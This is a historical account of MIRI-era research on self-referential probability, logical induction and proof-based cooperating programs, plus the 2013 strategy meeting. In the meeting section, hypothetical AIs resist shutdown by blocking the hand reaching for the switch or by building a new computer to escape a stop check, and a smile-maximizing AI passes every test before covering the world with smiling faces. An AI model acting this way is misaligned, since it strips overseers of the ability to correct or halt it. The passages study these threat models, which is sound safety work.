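The workshops produced two more results about programs that reason about themselves or each other. The first developed an idea Christiano brought to Berkeley in November 2012, a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The second came from the three-week workshop of April 2013. It uses Löb's theorem, which had been an obstacle to self-trust, to let two programs cooperate when neither can force the other to.

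### Tarski's theorem

A machine needs a word for "true" to state that everything its formal system proves is true. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, logicians could use known methods of self-reference to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction, so the definition of truth must be faulty.

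Logicians usually respond either by defining truth for each language in a richer language or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. The first response leads to the same sort of hierarchy as the countdown of formal systems that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to escape. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász disliked the second because nothing in such a language can test whether a sentence is undefined. Once people care about self-reference, many sentences they want to use besides the paradoxes turn out to be undefined.

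In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the four tried assigning probabilities to sentences instead. MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). A language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities that is very nearly right, although it still cannot contain its own truth predicate.

### Being almost right about yourself

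A *model* is a mathematical world in which the axioms are true and every question has an answer, including those the axioms leave open. Christiano's group called an assignment of probabilities *coherent* if the probability of each sentence is the share of models in which it is true, where some models may count for more than others. A coherent assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0.

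Write P(φ) for the probability the system really gives to a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the system's own term for that number. The group required the following for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

If the system assigns a sentence a probability strictly between two fractions, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does so. The principle lets the system determine its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but does not make it assign probability 1 to any exact value.

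That restriction avoids the paradox. For example, a sentence G might mean "my probability is less than 1", or P('G') < 1. If the system gave G a probability of 0.8, then by the principle it would be certain that the probability lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and therefore below 1. That is what G states, so the system would be certain of G, and the probability would be 1 instead of 0.8. The same argument rules out every other value below 1.

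So P(G) must be 1. The system is then certain that P('G') is less than 1 and, by the principle, that it is more than 0.9, more than 0.99, and so on. These beliefs do not contradict one another. If the principle also covered exact values, the system would be certain that P('G') equals 1 and would contradict itself. Seen from outside, G is false because its probability is 1, so the system is certain of a falsehood, but its error about its own probability is smaller than any positive fraction.

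Other sentences get values in between. If a sentence means "my probability is less than 30%", the system gives it a probability of exactly 30%. The system also assigns probability 1 to that figure being within a millionth of 30%, but only a 30% chance to its being slightly below 30% and a 70% chance to its being 30% or higher.

### Why such an assignment exists

The 30% sentence also shows how the proof works. Suppose we give the system its own probability for the sentence, to within any margin but never exactly, and ask what probability it should then assign. If the number is below 30%, the sentence is true, so the answer should be 100%. If the number is above 30%, the answer should be 0%. If the number is 30%, the actual value could be slightly above or below it, so any answer from 0% to 100% is allowed. A graph of the allowed answers against the number given therefore runs along 100%,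 drops vertically at 30% and continues along 0%. The line where the answer equals the number given has to cross this graph, and it does so on the vertical part, at 30%. If the system had to treat 30% as exact, the sentence would be false there and the only allowed answer would be 0%. The graph would then have a gap instead of a vertical part, and the line could pass through the gap.

Christiano's group did the same for all sentences at once.

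1. Consider every coherent assignment of probabilities that is certain of the axioms.
2. For each assignment P, list all the true statements that put one of P's values strictly between two fractions. Then collect all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list.
3. This collection is never empty, because one can interpret the system's symbol for its probabilities as P itself. If two assignments belong to it, so does any mixture of them. The collections also change without gaps as P changes, like the graph with the vertical part.
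4. Under these conditions, a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection. That assignment is certain of every true statement of this kind about itself, as the principle requires.

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in the same way to prove that games have equilibria. The theorem guarantees that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to find it.

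### No computer can run it

No algorithm for this exists, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later post on work with Sam Eisenstat, explains why. A coherent assignment gives 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute. If a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy, one could run it on any sentence until the estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. That would sort all sentences into two groups, with everything provable in one and everything refutable in the other. Logicians have known for decades that no program can do this for arithmetic. Coherence alone causes the difficulty, even without self-reference.

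The post also describes an assignment that a computer could calculate if it had a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. To make this work, the construction ensures that the underlying axioms can prove very little about the assignment's behavior. That is a drawback for a machine meant to reason about itself, although one commenter thought the machine could compensate by observing its own probabilities.

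### Flaws that turned up later

Christiano's group already knew that the system, although it obeys the principle, could not be certain that the principle holds for every sentence. They hoped some weaker version might work. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports a stronger negative result, that the system cannot give any probability above zero to the claim that it is coherent and obeys such a principle. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives, so a machine cannot start with a low probability for this claim and raise it through experience, as the researchers had hoped. This result is much like the Löbian obstacle.

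Another flaw is that the system gives a probability of zero to the whole numbers being just 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits the result to Fallenstein, derives it from the probabilities described above. The system gives probability 1 to P('G') being less than 1, and also to its being more than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. By the usual rules of probability, if every statement on an endless list has probability 1, so does the whole list. The system must therefore give probability 1 to the gap between P('G') and 1 being greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Such a gap can exist only if some whole numbers are larger than all the ordinary ones. Logicians know of models with such "nonstandard" numbers, but almost nobody means them when talking about counting. Dropping the rule about endless lists avoids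 the flaw, but leaves a weaker kind of probability.

A machine that believes in unreachable numbers may also believe in dates that never arrive. A series of machines that trust each other in this way can all be certain that someone will press the button, although nobody ever does. Fallenstein's short 2014 report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), describes this failure, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes it in a simpler setting. One commenter found it hard to care about the problem because infinite situations seem so unlikely. The commenter's best reason for caring was that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this leaves out part of human reasoning. Someone replied that researchers can design agents that press the button, but that those agents do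 not trust their successors in the way one would like. Rewarding the machines less for later presses might solve the problem, because a very late press would then be worth almost nothing.

The principle is also a weak guide to choice. A reader of the draft imagined an agent choosing between a certain $5 and a bet that pays $10 unless a sentence with a probability of 10% is true. The bet is worth $9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the bet a probability of zero, and the principle then puts almost no limits on what it believes would happen if it took the bet. It can believe that the bet would pay nothing, and so take the $5, which makes its prediction correct. Fallenstein had run into similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for this use.

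### Logical induction

Mathematicians are also uncertain about questions the axioms do settle. Nobody knows offhand whether some very distant digit of π is a 7, but most people would give it a probability of about 10%. A coherent assignment has to give the claim a probability of 1 or 0, because the axioms determine every digit. In a report that MIRI announced in *New report* (2014), Christiano, by then a research associate, suggested a way to relax the demand for consistency so that a limited reasoner could still draw useful conclusions.

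Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, all at MIRI, found a more general solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents therefore means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem-prover outputs new theorems each day, and in the meantime shares are bought and sold by traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

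Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share each time and would have to pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, gaining 10 cents a share on average. To stop these losses, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents, even though it can't calculate the digits. Its prices adjust in the same way to any other pattern that a fast program can exploit, often long before the theorem-prover reaches the sentences involved. A logical inductor can learn from the fact that 90% of similar statements were true, which Hahn had argued in December 2013 that Demski's method could not do.

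Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to build one. Oscar Cunningham described the method in a comment on Yuan's (2016) explanation, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. The algorithm combines all the traders into one large firm and looks for prices at which the firm would not trade. If the firm cannot profit, none of the traders can. For such prices to exist, each trader's orders must change smoothly as the price changes, so a trader may not, for example, buy everything just below 60 cents and sell everything just above. As in the earlier proof, a jump could mean that no solution exists.

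This algorithm improved on Christiano's result in several ways. A computer can run it in principle. Its probabilities become coherent only in the limit, so it can assign a probability below 1 to a theorem that nobody has proved yet. It comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox, and it learns to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones.

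Garrabrant and colleagues called their work "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of the subject. The algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computing power, and most of the theorems describe what happens eventually, with poor guarantees about how long it takes. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, including decisions about what to think about next.

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised this last point in the comments on Yuan's post. He thought the most interesting part of a mathematician's judgment was using analogy to tell which conjectures are plausible, and he expected the algorithm to contribute little there. Benson-Tilsen answered that the algorithm would pick up an analogy if a fast program could write out two lists of statements whose answers usually matched. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, found that interesting but doubted that many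 real analogies could be put in that form. The theorem still holds, but it describes a reasoner that eventually learns any pattern a fast program can use. It doesn't explain how to find the useful patterns in a reasonable time.

### Two programs and a dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play only once, neither can reward or punish the other later, and most game theorists conclude that rational players will defect.

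The game theorist Anatol Rapoport disagreed. He argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other player thinks as you do. In the 1980s several researchers replaced this assumption with something more exact by making the players computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing.

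R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz discussed the same program in 2004 and defined a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium, since a player who changes the code loses the other's cooperation. But if one programmer adds a comment to the code or translates it into another language, both programs defect.

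*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) has the programs look for proofs about each other. If each program instead ran the other to see what it does, they would never finish, because each would run the other running the first, and so on.

### FairBot

*FairBot* cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

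Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though the reason is harder to see. Each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is programmed to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected the programs to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid reason for expecting cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, had proved the result earlier in an unpublished draft.

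1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then each half is provable, so by step 2 both are true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning from the programs' code. It therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
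5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem was a problem for the greenhouse machine because a system that can prove a statement would be true if provable can also prove the statement itself. Here the programmers want that result. It would be just as consistent for both programs to defect, but they cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. By the same argument, two programs that cooperated unless they could prove the other would defect would both defect.

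The proof uses only what each FairBot does, so the programs don't have to be copies of each other. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different formal systems.

No program can score 3 points against FairBot, so a player choosing which program to submit against it can get at most 2. Someone could object that when two FairBots play, each should defect once it has its proof and take 3 points, since the other's choice no longer depends on it. Critch answered that this outcome is impossible, because a program that defected at that point would have different code, and its opponent would have read that code and found no proof of cooperation. Defecting looks better only if one holds the opponent's action fixed, and there is no good reason to do that when players can read each other's code.

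### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, which always cooperates, although FairBot could safely defect and get 3 points. *PrudentBot* avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against *DefectBot*, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

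PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second test, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To predict this, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists, which PA alone cannot do because that would amount to PA proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

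The table gives the points for each pair of programs, with the score of the program in the first column listed first. *CliqueBot* is the group's name for the earlier program that cooperates only with identical code.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2–2 | 2–2 | 2–2 | 1–1 |
| PrudentBot | 2–2 | 2–2 | 3–0 | 1–1 |
| CliqueBot | 1–1 | 1–1 | 3–0 | 1–1 |

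Barasz and colleagues proved that an agent of this general type must use a third program, as PrudentBot does, to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, so it cannot distinguish them by checking only how they will act toward it.

Barasz and colleagues used a joke about the common cold to answer the objection that it is mean to exploit a program that always cooperates. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something that puts its host in hospital. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by staying mild, yet nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by infecting friends. The example works because people do not care about viruses. If they care about the other player, the payoffs change, and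 the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best possible one, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Even within the group's own class of proof-based agents, if two agents ever behave differently, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues thought such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not turn that into an exact standard by which PrudentBot was better than other programs.

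On whether the theorem implies that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, they wrote, "In a word, no, not yet." Real players seldom get a complete and reliable copy of each other's code, and the proofs might take far too long to find. Games with several good outcomes are also harder. Two programs that can read each other's code may both benefit from agreeing but have no way to choose which agreement to make, and three programs dividing a prize by majority vote would also face shifting alliances.

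### Limited computing power

FairBot as described can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues said that versions with limited searches would work too, because logicians already knew forms of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Critch worked this out in detail in 2016, while at MIRI.

His FairBot takes a number *k* and searches only proofs of fewer than *k* characters. He needed a new version of Löb's theorem because the original does not account for proof length. Suppose a statement p(*k*) depends on *k*, and the formal system proves, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof shorter than some limit, then p(*k*) is true. Critch showed that the system then proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided the limit grows fast enough as *k* increases. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, the limit only has to grow faster than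 the number of digits in *k*, because a proof about a particular *k* has to include that number.

If p(*k*) means "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate", the theorem implies that they cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits. Two such programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and to search through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

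This makes the programs possible to run but not practical. Critch did not calculate the threshold, and a simple search quickly becomes infeasible, because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. A cleverer search could find a proof sooner, but a FairBot that faces a defector has to rule out every short enough proof before it gives up.

### Publication and use by others

The paper on probabilistic truth circulated as a draft on the Institute's website, and Christiano presented the work in October 2013 to a logic seminar at Harvard, which MIRI recorded in *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher then in Munich, cited the draft in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* but instead adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. As a result, her system sometimes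 specifies only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Christiano's group had found a similar response unsatisfying.

Logical induction got further. Garrabrant's group published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. Yuan presented the original paper on a blog widely read by mathematicians and hoped more of them would take it up. He was not a complete outsider, since Barasz and colleagues had thanked him for comments on their work. In 2025 Demski and colleagues were still trying to apply both lines of work to the problem of machines that trust their successors.

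Game theorists could use the work on cooperation more easily, because it answered a question they had already asked. LaVictoire was first author of the version that appeared in 2014 at a workshop of AAAI, a major AI conference. Critch's theorem appeared in 2019 in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, where specialists with no stake in the Institute's predictions could check it. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell wrote another paper on games between programs that read each other's code.

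Other researchers found ways for programs to cooperate without proofs. One program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Two of these programs do not run each other forever, because eventually one cooperates without running the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, although they reach their decisions in completely different ways. This is better evidence that FairBot's cooperation is robust than a match between two FairBots, since the other program was not designed around Löb's theorem.

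*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) studies AI agents whose strategies depend on each other's code, and uses FairBot as a worked example in its theory. An appendix repeats the argument from Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots can cooperate in equilibrium. The paper's agents do not have to search for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

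## The dispute in late 2013 over whether the mathematics mattered

Karnofsky called a meeting in the autumn of 2013 because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt kept telling each other that the Institute's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The three met with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October. The group recorded the conversation and released a 62-page edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. (Open Philanthropy is the grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell Labs.) MIRI also posted a short summary of the disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted. Yudkowsky thought the draft expressed several of his views poorly and wrote his own versions, and Steinhardt included them alongside his originals.

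Karnofsky wanted to know whether safety has to be built into an AI from the start, whether the Institute should try to involve academics, and whether its research agenda was any good. After lunch he pointed out that the participants had not yet discussed the agenda. They never discussed it fully, but much of what they said about the other two questions is relevant to it.

### Tests and proofs

Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be robust without strong assumptions. Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far harder to predict than a Mars rover. Amodei asked whether that was a reason to try harder to get formal guarantees, or to give up on them and think in statistical terms.

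Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees for what they actually covered. If someone made 1,000 independent draws from a barrel and nothing went wrong, he would accept that the next draw had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But he argued that a superintelligent machine would have options that no earlier version had, so testing it 10,000 times in simulation and then releasing it would be like drawing 10,000 times from one barrel and once from another.

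He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, so it passes every test. Later it gains the ability to manufacture smiling faces directly, and it covers the world with them.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this machine implausible. Making people smile would require a detailed understanding of them, so it seemed odd for the machine's goal to be so crude. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, and that a machine that couldn't cope with change would break long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the machine understands the difference between happiness and smiles, and achieves its goal both before and after the change. He said the programmers have misunderstood the machine because they have seen only its behavior.

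The reply depends on a difference between beliefs and values. If a machine believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. If a tenth of its goals change, no prediction fails, so the rest of the system has no way to detect the change. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together, so that most potentially dangerous AIs would fail at something else first. Yudkowsky said that an AI had to work in order to be safe but could work without being safe.

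They also disagreed about how much a machine would learn about human values just by predicting people. Steinhardt expected the machine to form a concept of what people actually want, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts about them, but he thought nothing would connect that concept to the machine's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the machine would form the concept at all. For example, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Someone trying to help a person might ask what that person would choose without this quirk. A machine trying only to manipulate the person would need to know about the quirk, but would have no reason to work out what the person would want without it.

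This is a good argument against judging an AI's goals from its behavior alone, but it doesn't yet show that proof is necessary, since a reliable way of looking inside the machine might work just as well.

Steinhardt defended his side more fully in an essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. Frequentist methods are designed to guarantee good performance over repeated trials, and critics say they rely on strong assumptions about where the data come from. He answered with online learning, in which a program makes one decision after another and learns from each result. For example, a bettor who sees how other people bet before each horse race can follow a simple rule and do almost as well over many races as the best of them, whatever the horses do. The rule doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, which is the assumption Yudkowsky had objected to in the case of the barrel.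 But the guarantee covers only the total over many races and requires a limit on how much the bettor can lose in any one of them, while Yudkowsky was worried about a single loss that ends the betting.

Yudkowsky's case for proof was that it keeps the risk of error from building up over many steps. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a post by Muehlhauser from three weeks before the meeting, quotes a message Yudkowsky wrote in 2005. He did not think that proofs were certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Independent chances of failure, by contrast, accumulate. For example, if each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the machine's goals, a thousand rewrites have a 63% chance of ruining them at least once.

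At the meeting he explained that the theorems would be about the machine's reasoning and not about the world, which logic describes badly. He had trouble saying what they would state. They could not prove that the machine updates its probabilities correctly, because no computer can do that in full, and he thought that proving it comes close was probably out of reach too. He settled on proving that each rewrite can be expected to improve the machine's reasoning without adding a new chance of error.

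Muehlhauser wanted tests and backup hardware as well as proofs, as in a space mission. The two sides were therefore closer than the words "proof" and "testing" suggest, but they disagreed about whether the core of the system had to have a proof. In his October post, Muehlhauser wrote that a Friendly AI with a proof might work and that one without it "definitely won't work". He gave several reasons why a proof might not be enough, but very little support for the claim that an AI without one would fail, which was the claim Steinhardt doubted.

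### How early safety has to come in

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making an AGI project's machine safe by handing the project some results thirty years later. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from programs that only have to solve a problem cheaply.

Amodei tested the idea on a hypothetical vision system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years. It could guide a robot or a plane, but it had learned from data, and nobody could say exactly what it was doing inside. He asked whether Yudkowsky would use it in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he basically would, provided that people understood the learning method and the system only reported what it saw. He was much more nervous about parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that choose changes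 to the AI itself. He thought engineers might be able to reuse pieces of a carelessly built AI in a safe one, but he did not think they could make the careless AI safe by adding to it.

That is a much narrower demand than building every part with safety in mind. It covers the overall design and whatever approves the rewrites, the part that the work on tiling agents addressed. Steinhardt still saw a trade-off between technical work and persuasion. The more technical work researchers do on safety, the later a project can adopt it. Building it in from the first day takes the least technical work but the most persuasion, because someone has to convince the builders before they start.

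Karnofsky accepted that the philosophical problems would need solving, but wanted to leave them until people could experiment with advanced AI and use its help. Yudkowsky expected that by then there might be no time left. He also surprised Amodei by conceding that someone could build a question-answering machine with no goals. He thought this would take 50 years longer than building a Friendly AI, because a machine without goals could not help design itself.

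Amodei decided that the central disagreement was about transparency, or how easily people will be able to see what an AI is doing inside. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He was pessimistic because AI researchers had always looked first for something that worked and only afterwards tried to explain it. In the same exchange he said that neural networks had lost. Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer ones came with better theory and internals that people could inspect. He had misjudged where the field was going, but he was right that people would build the networks first and try to understand them later.

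### An obstacle that might not be one

One of Steinhardt's first objections was that AI researchers did not generally consider reflection, a machine's reasoning about itself, an important problem. Later in the day, he tried to restate the Institute's case for working on the Löbian obstacle, describing it as a difficulty that any solution would probably have to overcome. Yudkowsky said it was "totally not" that. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said that it was not a big obstacle to AI, and that he valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it. He said a real theory of AI might get around it with some simple trick, or might never run into it.

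Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and had always taken it to mean that the obstacle was small, not that there might be no obstacle. Yudkowsky was puzzled that the point was so hard to get across. He then described how much various failures would surprise him. He thought the obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. It would be sad, but still plausible, if all the work on it taught nobody anything about reflection. He thought it substantially less likely that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He would be astonished if someone showed him that the intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about.

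So the Institute's best-known open problem was a practice problem for its author. It is reasonable to start on a hard subject with a tractable part, but the results then matter only if they carry over to reflection in general. No one at the meeting proposed a way to find out whether they did.

Steinhardt was much more excited about a different problem, which he had heard from Christiano. The problem is how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a person's goals if it is supposed to pursue them but doesn't know what they are. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI learns a species' goals from its brains without gaining a reason to rewrite the brains. This is closer to what most people would call making AI safe. Steinhardt could explain why the problem mattered but could not state it formally, and Yudkowsky said that none of his other problems was as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

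He also estimated that finding the right rule for learning an AI's goals would be 10% of the work of building a Friendly AI, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the machine improved itself. That estimate makes the mathematics of self-trust look central, but it is hard to reconcile with what he had told Karnofsky in 2012, that most of the work was choosing the right thing to prove.

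The group then spent some time trying to state a new problem precisely. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that rewrites itself but never removes its own shutdown button.

1. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the computer the mind is running on. The mind would build itself another computer as soon as it could.
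2. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can, on the condition that it always shuts down when a certain light in the sky comes on. Yudkowsky answered that if this agent saw a hand reaching for the switch, it would put its own hand in the way.
3. Steinhardt said he now understood the problem. He thought that the easy version was not very interesting and that the hard version depended on other problems that nobody had solved, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world. He would not work on it yet.

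Each time Steinhardt stated a problem exactly enough to solve, the statement left out what Yudkowsky cared about. Both men could see this at once, because everyone knows what it means for a person to be able to switch a machine off. It is much harder to tell whether an exact statement about formal systems has left out something important about AI.

### Would academics do the work?

Yudkowsky did not expect academics to make much progress on Friendly AI. People he met with ideas about it almost never asked how those ideas could fail, though anyone trained in computer security does this routinely. He said he had thrown out about ten of his own theories before arriving at *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now considered bad too.

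Karnofsky replied that people say foolish things about any subject they have not taken seriously, and stop when it becomes a real field. In his view academics lacked only cause neutrality, the habit of choosing a problem by how much it matters. If something else drew them to Friendly AI, their ordinary skills would be enough for the work. Amodei complained that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence that he had skills others lacked came from Friendly AI, a subject hardly anyone else worked on. Amodei asked for an example from any other field and did not get one. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was judging people by whether they agreed with things he found obvious.

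Yudkowsky said he had no theory of why others did badly and didn't need one. He would believe in their ability when he saw it, and he thought Fallenstein might be developing it after many weeks of work. He also withdrew part of his claim, saying he had not been especially self-critical as a beginner but had assumed the problem was so hard that his first ideas could not be right.

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it had to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people. Yudkowsky could not see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without someone having learned to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He estimated that most of the knowledge needed for a Friendly AI was knowledge of how to build an AI well, and publishing it would also help careless developers.

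Muehlhauser was confused by the suggestion that he was not engaging academia, since he spent much of his working time trying to do so. The disagreement was partly about which academics to engage. Karnofsky wanted him to spend more time with people like Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the right skills.

They also differed about how to present the problems. Amodei thought the Institute should explain in plain English what it was worried about and let researchers work out the formal version. Yudkowsky thought he had to solve about 80% of a problem before anyone else would finish it, though he put the figure for the Löbian obstacle nearer to 50%. MIRI's summary lists Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but in the conversation Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's method to attract more people because it offers them an easy paper. That method works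 only for problems that someone has already made nearly exact, and those may not be the ones that matter most.

### Muehlhauser's reasons for the change

Muehlhauser told the meeting that he had his own reasons for moving the Institute to technical research, and that they were more spread out than Yudkowsky's:

- Someone had to start making technical progress, and nobody else was going to.
- Some questions of strategy can be answered only by trying to build the thing. He wanted to know, for example, how many designs that narrowly miss being Friendly would be worse than one that simply ignores people.
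- Technical problems attract more intelligent people than strategy does, and those people may later turn to strategy. He was already getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.
- Academics pay more attention to technical work.
- Other organizations had taken over the Institute's earlier work on strategy, training and community building.

The first reason assumes that the research is relevant, which was the point in dispute. The third and fourth are about recruitment and reputation, and would apply equally to any hard, attractive mathematics with some connection to AI. The last is about dividing up the work. Only the second connects the research to the truth about AI, but only if the problems are actually parts of building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said later that day that the most developed of these problems might not be.

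These were sensible reasons for the director of a small charity, because the Institute needed able people and could not have learned much without recruiting them. But these reasons give an outsider little reason to think that the theorems will matter.

Muehlhauser also came to doubt the recruiting argument. In April 2013 MIRI had counted it as an advantage that a mathematician could work on a precise problem without thinking it socially important, but by January 2014 he had found that this often did not help. In another conversation with Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published, he said that people who treat the problems as material for a mathematics journal can work all day on something close to the Institute's interests and produce nothing of value to it, and that the people who had contributed most by far were thinking about Friendly AI as they worked. The people whom mathematics made easier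 to attract were therefore the least likely to help, and the Institute again had to persuade people that AI was dangerous.

### How the Institute judged its year

In February 2014 Muehlhauser reviewed the previous year's research. His impression was that 2013 had produced about as much public work on Friendly AI as the previous thirteen years. He called this good but not particularly surprising, since the Institute had never before made a point of producing such work in public. He also explained that by "Friendly AI research" he mostly meant whatever Yudkowsky thought of as Friendly AI research, so the comparison depended largely on Yudkowsky's judgment of which work counted.

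The participants' youth was a practical problem, because older researchers would have known more of the existing results and tools and been better at writing papers for review. Poor communication may help to explain why less independent work followed than Muehlhauser had hoped. Perhaps the most common complaint he heard from the leading researchers he most wanted as collaborators was that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding. That complaint is awkward for the Institute's strategy, which it had chosen because outsiders can easily pick up exact problems. Steinhardt told him in January that Yudkowsky wrote to persuade people, and that skeptical readers did not necessarily want that.

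Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For example, engineers had studied "adjustable autonomy", the question of when a machine should act alone and when it should hand control to a person. He took this earlier work as a sign that the Institute's research could fit into ordinary academic fields. It is also modest evidence that some of the problems were not unique to the Institute's view of AI.

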